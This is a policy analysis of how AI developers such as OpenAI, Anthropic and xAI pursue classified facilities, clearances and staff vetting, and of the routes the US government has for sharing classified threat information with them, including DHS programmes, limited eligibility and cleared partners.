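OpenAI's job notices describe the largest programme. The notice for its head of industrial security covers the design, accreditation and management of "multiple SCIFs and controlled areas as needed", as part of a programme in San Francisco, Washington and New York. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, online in June 2026, advertises a San Francisco post that involves construction and accreditation. It mentions fixed facility checklists, the forms used to describe a SCIF to the accrediting official.

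By late 2026, the emphasis in OpenAI's job notices had shifted towards running classified facilities. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, online in late November, describes a role overseeing the accreditation, operation and modification of both SCIFs and special access facilities. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, from about September, describes a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance and access requests for employees on classified programmes. A company would hardly need this much administration for occasional briefings, so OpenAI probably has some classified space already or expects to have it soon. However, the notices do not confirm that any room is accredited.

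Anthropic started planning for classified rooms early. Its job notice *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, online in February 2025, includes designing and supporting SCIFs under ICD 705 among the duties. The notice links the job to the company's work with government agencies to test models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. A separate Anthropic notice, for a role planning security at new offices, is much weaker evidence because it only lists experience with SCIF standards as an advantage.

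The most informative Anthropic job notice, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, dates from about August 2026. According to the notice, the industrial security team "owns the company's Facility Security Clearances", and the specialist would handle staff changes on classified contracts, including ones involving SCI. It also mentions "continued compliance", so Anthropic very probably held at least one clearance at the time. The notice does not give the clearance level or name the legal entity. The specialist would be the team's second hire.

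xAI appears to have looked for existing classified rooms. Its *Facility Security Officer* job posting, which was online by August 2025 and has since closed, lists "searching for and validating" SCIFs near the company's offices among the daily tasks. That could mean sharing or renting accredited space, which would be quicker than building it. The posting also mentions creating and maintaining paperwork for xAI's Defense Department facility clearance, but it doesn't make clear whether xAI held that clearance or was still trying to get it. After the merger, SpaceXAI's *Member Of Technical Staff* posting, online in June 2026, required an active Top Secret clearance for a government infrastructure job in Palo Alto or Washington.

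Google depends less on a new programme of this kind because it already sells a version of its cloud for Secret and Top Secret work that runs without an internet connection. Customers can install it at their own sites.

In nearly all their notices for security posts, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ask for people who already hold clearances. Hiring cleared people shortens the wait for staff, but the companies have to compete with defence contractors for them. Anthropic offered $340,000 to $400,000 a year for its facility security officer in 2025.

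None of these notices shows what DCSA decided about the companies' foreign investors. If Anthropic held a clearance in August 2026, DCSA or another agency must have found its Gulf and Singaporean investors acceptable, accepted some form of mitigation, or still been negotiating it.

### Staff who are not US citizens

Citizenship rules may restrict an AI developer's classified work more than its foreign shareholders do. Only US citizens can get ordinary personnel clearances. The NISPOM allows a "limited access authorisation" for a foreign citizen with rare skills urgently needed for a specific contract, if no suitable American is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

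This authorisation is of little use to the security team or for most advanced AI work. It does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence, communications security or nuclear weapons data. It also excludes anything the government has not approved for release to the person's country. A Canadian researcher might use it to fix a model on one Secret logistics contract, but could not read a report about foreign spies or work in a SCIF unescorted.

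#### The objection that laboratories depend on foreign researchers

Critics argue that strict nationality rules would cut developers off from many of their best people. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a July 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also cites a study finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 had taken their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. According to the Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), immigrants founded two-thirds of the top American AI start-ups.

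These figures show that the industry relies heavily on foreign talent, but they overstate how many people the clearance rules exclude. Someone born in Shanghai who has become an American citizen can apply for a clearance, although investigators will look closely at any remaining foreign ties. Someone who studied at Oxford counts as foreign-educated even if they are American. Developers do not publish how many of their researchers are not US citizens, which is the number that matters most here.

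The objection is also weaker for a room or an office than for an enclave. A developer can find ten American security analysts without disturbing its research. Doing its most advanced training inside a classified enclave, however, would exclude every researcher without a clearance, including Americans who had not yet obtained one. Keeping the main model outside and sending copies in avoids most of this harm, but repairs are slower when something goes wrong inside.

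#### When restrictions reach unclassified models

Foreign employees can lose access even to unclassified models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

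The episode involved export controls, not classification. Under those controls, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California counts as an export to that person's country. This can affect a researcher in much the same way as a classification decision, and it can affect far more people, because most of a developer's staff work on its unclassified models.

#### Vetting by risk

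Just Security proposes that developers screen employees by the damage they could do, instead of excluding people by nationality. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons and hacking abilities would have their foreign contacts reviewed, such as regular travel to a country of concern or business ties there. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks modelled on those for government clearances.

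The Quincy Institute makes a similar case for research in general. It accepts that theft and hidden conflicts of interest are real problems, and it favours tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. But it argues that excluding people by nationality would drive talent away and help China build up its own research.

The main advantage of vetting by risk is that it also covers Americans. A citizen with large debts may be easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit than a French colleague with none, and a rule based only on passports would miss this. But if vetting counts contacts with a country as a risk, it could still exclude many of the people it is meant to keep. A Chinese researcher with parents in Beijing, for example, will have regular contact with China however loyal he or she is to the company.

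Employment law is another difficulty. California gives people the right to request certain background reports that an employer commissions from an outside firm. A witness from the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this right can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because they cannot safely show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

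Government help could avoid the problem. NSPM-11 directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These could include help with vetting staff and securing data centres. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation about access. This would be practical, but an employee who lost a job because of an unexplained recommendation would have little chance of correcting a mistake, so a fair version would need some independent review.

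Private vetting, however good, would not give foreign researchers access to a SCIF. It cannot replace a government clearance, and the citizenship rule would still apply to those who passed. But risk-based vetting could let foreign researchers keep working on the unclassified model that cleared colleagues later install in an enclave.

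## Ways to share classified information without an ordinary facility clearance

The government can share some classified information with a developer that has no ordinary facility clearance, and the best way depends on why the developer lacks one. If the developer has no sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) might admit it to a programme for critical infrastructure, or an agency could brief a few of its employees as individuals. If its investors refuse mitigation, an agency can request limited eligibility for a single project. If officials decide that no mitigation would be enough, the developer will probably have to work through a cleared partner and rely on unclassified warnings.

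### The Homeland Security programme for critical infrastructure

DHS runs the classified critical infrastructure protection programme to share secret information about cyber threats with companies that operate vital services. DHS said in 2018 that the programme, often called "the Hybrid", sponsors clearances for industry experts who are not employees or contractors of another federal agency. A developer that joined would therefore not need a classified contract, which is the main obstacle for developers that want only briefings.

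Under the eCFR text, the Secretary of Homeland Security can decide which people and organisations take part. DHS also performs duties similar to a facility security officer's, so a participant may need fewer security staff of its own.

The programme is for cybersecurity, so it would suit a report that foreign hackers had broken into a developer's cloud supplier. It might not cover a report that a foreign intelligence service had recruited one of the developer's engineers.

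#### Admitting a company under foreign influence

DHS can sponsor a company under FOCI, but the company can't avoid mitigation this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary must propose suitable measures to the other agencies that have authority to clear companies. The Secretary must also ensure that the release of classified information meets three limits:

1. The government has authorised the information for release to the foreign country involved.
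2. The information is not classified under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapons data.
3. The release does not interfere with the company's compliance with other agencies' rules, such as arms-export controls.

The first limit could make the programme nearly useless to a developer with Gulf investors. If DHS treated the imaginary developer as under the influence of a Gulf state, the developer could receive only information that the United States was willing to release to that state. This would almost certainly exclude reports about the state's own spies. The rule refers to a single "country involved", which leaves unclear how it applies when investors come from several countries. A cautious official would probably require permission to release the information to each of them.

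An ordinary clearance with a board resolution has no such limit, so a developer that can find a sponsor may learn more through the ordinary process, even though it takes longer.

If the other agencies agree that the mitigation is sufficient, DHS can sign an information-sharing agreement with the company. If any of them disagrees, the Secretary may ask the President's national security adviser to decide. The intelligence agencies therefore can't block an agreement on their own, but DHS would have to be willing to take a dispute over one developer to the White House.

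#### Whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures*, the law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

An AI developer could meet this definition if so many hospitals, banks and military units depended on its models that a long outage would do serious damage. The definition fits the theft of model weights less well, because the developer's copy still works after a spy steals another. The risk that thieves might use a stolen model to attack the power grid is a good reason to protect the model, but the vital asset in that argument is the grid.

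Large cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft can more easily argue that they operate critical infrastructure, because the government has long treated information technology as a critical sector. The case is less clear for a company that mainly trains models. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI security, calls for collaboration with "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The wording suggests that its drafters had two groups in mind, although a company could belong to both.

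The Secretary's discretion probably matters more than the definition, because the rule's wording would easily allow the Secretary to admit a leading developer to the programme. No AI developer is publicly known to have joined.

### Limited eligibility for one project

A limited eligibility determination gives a company access to classified information for a "single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". It has two forms, one for companies whose foreign influence has not been mitigated and one for cases unrelated to foreign influence.

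#### Companies that have not mitigated foreign influence

Suppose the Japanese corporation owned 55% of the imaginary developer and refused to sign a special security agreement or a proxy agreement, but the Navy needed the developer's engineers to repair a model on one Secret system. The Navy could ask DCSA for limited eligibility, which is available in "exceptional circumstances" when a company is unable or unwilling to accept mitigation.

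The Navy would have to show a compelling need, confirm that the developer could not perform the contract without classified access, and accept the risk of leaving the corporation's influence in place. The last requirement probably deters many officials, because they would have to answer for any leak.

The United States must normally also have an industrial security agreement with the investor's government. Without one, DCSA can grant limited eligibility only in extraordinary circumstances, and the company must then follow all NISPOM provisions.

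Where there is an agreement, managers other than the facility security officer may be citizens of the investor's country if that country has given the United States suitable security assurances. If the investor is Japanese, for example, a Japanese chief executive could stay in the job, but a Canadian one could not rely on this exception to the usual rule because the foreign influence does not come from Canada.

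The developer would get much less than it would from an ordinary clearance:

- The limits on access apply to all its employees, including Americans.
- DCSA confirms the eligibility only to the agency that requested it, so a second agency would need to make its own request.
- Releases must follow the national policy on disclosing classified information to other countries. Only disclosure officials can see that policy, so the developer could not check in advance what it might receive.
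- The eligibility ends when the project no longer requires it.

Limited eligibility is not available for work that requires proscribed information if a foreign government has "ownership or control" over the company. The provision sets no ownership threshold. The general list of FOCI factors refers to state ownership "in whole or in part", and this provision omits those words, which suggests that a passive 7% holding would not trigger the bar. A developer with sovereign investors should still ask before relying on that reading. If a Gulf state clearly controlled the developer, limited eligibility could cover ordinary Secret work at most.

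A foreign government can also sponsor the American subsidiary of a foreign company, but only for access to that government's own classified information. Japan's defence ministry could use this route to hire the Japanese-owned developer, but the sponsorship would not give the developer access to American intelligence.

#### Cases unrelated to foreign influence

An agency may want to give a company access to one project, perhaps a classified test of a single unreleased model, without making it eligible for others. The company must still meet the ordinary conditions for a clearance, so it has to deal with any FOCI first. The agency must describe a compelling need, explain why it wants to limit the eligibility, and accept the associated risk. A cleared contractor cannot sponsor this limited eligibility, though it can sponsor an ordinary clearance.

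The word "circumstance" could allow a briefing without a contract. An agency might treat a foreign intelligence service's attempt to steal a particular model as such a circumstance. This is more plausible for a developer without a FOCI problem, because the version for companies with unmitigated FOCI requires that access be essential to performing a contract or agreement. In either case, the agency would have to identify a legitimate government need.

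### Briefing individuals in government buildings

Agencies can clear and brief people without clearing their employer. The NISPOM leaves each agency free to give access to "any individual designated by them" and treats such decisions as outside the industrial programme. An agency can also take on a developer's employee as a consultant and handle the clearance itself. DHS created a separate Private Sector Clearance Program for officials at infrastructure companies who need classified information.

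If the briefing takes place in a government building and the documents stay there, the developer doesn't need a safe, a SCIF or a FOCI agreement. Its foreign ownership could still affect whether officials agree to the briefing. They would presumably hesitate to brief an executive whose pay and promotion depended on a foreign state.

Developers are hiring more people who might be suitable for classified briefings. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Those figures do not show how many hold clearances. Someone with current eligibility could probably attend a briefing soon after an agency agreed to it, because agencies normally accept each other's investigations. A former intelligence officer whose eligibility had lapsed would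 need a new eligibility decision.

As with a cleared security team, the main drawback is that people who attend a briefing can't tell uncleared colleagues what they learned. A head of security who controls the budget can replace a compromised program without giving the real reason, but a junior analyst would have to persuade a manager while hiding the best evidence. Agencies would therefore do well to choose people with the authority to act, and to agree with them beforehand on what they can do, since a sudden change might alert the spies.

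### Working through a cleared partner

A cleared cloud or software company can run a developer's model on a classified network and keep the data away from the developer's staff. The cleared company must hold the main contract and license the model from the developer, because the main contractor on classified work always needs a clearance.

This is probably the most practical way for a developer with unmanageable foreign influence to sell to customers that do classified work. The partner would still need to check each update for tampering by a foreign owner, and the agency might want the right to keep using an older version.

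The developer also takes a risk, because the partner may hold a full copy of the weights. Like a cleared subsidiary, the partner cannot pass classified warnings about spies to the developer, so the arrangement offers little help if the developer's main worry is theft.

A partner also does not protect a developer that is in conflict with the government. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, and to end those companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time for permitted reasons, which include sharing threat intelligence. An agency could therefore stop using a developer's models but keep warning it about attacks.

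### Declassified summaries and restricted warnings

Officials can remove the sources and methods from a classified report and share the rest without making it public. Agencies can share it as controlled unclassified information, a category with limits on storage and distribution. For example, an agency could send a developer a list of internet addresses that hackers were using. The developer's whole security team could read the list, including foreign employees if the distribution limits allowed.

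The government can sometimes provide a fix without sharing the intelligence behind it. Executive Order 14409 orders the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates the distribution of patches. AI companies can choose to take part. A developer that installs a patch is safer even if it never learns how the NSA found the flaw. This approach doesn't work for an employee recruited as a spy, because a useful warning has to identify the person or at least the team.

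### Comparing the routes

The speeds below are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| Route | Likely speed | Information the developer can see | What the developer may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS programme | Months, and longer if agencies disagree | Classified cyber threats; under FOCI, only what the investor's country may also receive | Depends on its agreement with DHS |
| Limited eligibility | Months | One project's information; nothing proscribed if a foreign state owns or controls the company | Classified material only with safeguarding approval |
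| Briefing individuals | Days or weeks for people with current eligibility, otherwise months | Anything within the person's clearance that the agency chooses to share | Nothing classified |
| Cleared partner | As soon as the partner can license and install the model | Nothing classified | Its own model and unclassified fault reports |
| Unclassified summary | Possibly hours in an emergency | Whatever officials can safely release | The summary, under any handling limits |

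A developer worried about espionage would probably do best to combine individual briefings with unclassified summaries. Two or three senior people would learn enough from the briefings to set priorities, and the rest of the security team could use the summaries. Limited eligibility makes more sense when an agency needs the developer's help.

### What the government arranged in 2026

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the published text of NSPM-11 changes the rules on facility clearances or foreign influence. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, which could address the subject without outsiders knowing.

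The memorandum's main offer to developers is a set of voluntary partnerships to protect advanced AI. Agencies had to develop these partnerships by early October 2026. Besides help with vetting staff and securing data centres, they may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, technical support like that given to defence contractors, and joint security research. A research agreement can support a request for a facility clearance, so joint research might solve the sponsorship problem for a developer with no other classified work.

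Under NSPM-11, officials must also start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. Members who handled classified material would need personal clearances. A developer might therefore have several cleared employees without a facility clearance, though those employees could use what they learned only as the government allowed.

Testing agreements give developers another regular channel to the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated their 2024 agreements, which remain in place alongside the newer ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Under the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, developers can also give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.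 A developer can show officials its own secrets without a clearance but needs one to see any classified results.

Outside experts have proposed going further. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres combine information from several agencies, often with outside partners. An AI centre would help developers most if their staff could work beside government analysts, which would require a way to clear those staff. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions.

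### Whether AI developers should have special rules

One argument for special rules is that the clearance system does not match the threat. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, says foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries, according to Constantin. Yet an AI developer may have no sponsor for a clearance, while a maker of routine military parts with far less valuable secrets can get one because it has a classified contract.

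Executive Order 14409 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". A developer could therefore argue that a briefing meant to prevent such a theft serves a legitimate government requirement, even without a contract. The argument is reasonable, but the order creates no enforceable rights, so an agency would have to be willing to act on the argument.

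One objection is that special access would favour the largest companies. The White House's framework for evaluating advanced models has raised a similar concern. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Fortune (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear such frameworks could entrench "government-approved" closed models. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed who has access to it among the unresolved questions.

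Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the arrangements. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His complaint concerns rules for releasing models and applies less to threat briefings, which have to stay secret to be useful. But if a few companies received both the rules and the briefings, competitors might reasonably suspect that officials were giving them more than security advice.

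A second objection is that if Congress or the President exempted AI developers from FOCI mitigation, a developer could take money from a foreign state, give that state a board seat and still receive intelligence about it. Other contractors have to limit their foreign investors' power first, and a foreign director is no less of a risk at an AI developer. The leading developers also don't seem to need an exemption, since their known foreign shareholdings would probably require only board resolutions.

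A narrower change would meet most of the need. The government could keep the ordinary FOCI rules but let an agency sponsor a developer for threat briefings alone, on published criteria that small companies could also meet. The DHS programme already does much the same for critical infrastructure, and extending it to developers would be simpler than creating a new system. To cover threats from the investors' own governments, however, the government would have to change the limit on what companies with foreign investors may receive.
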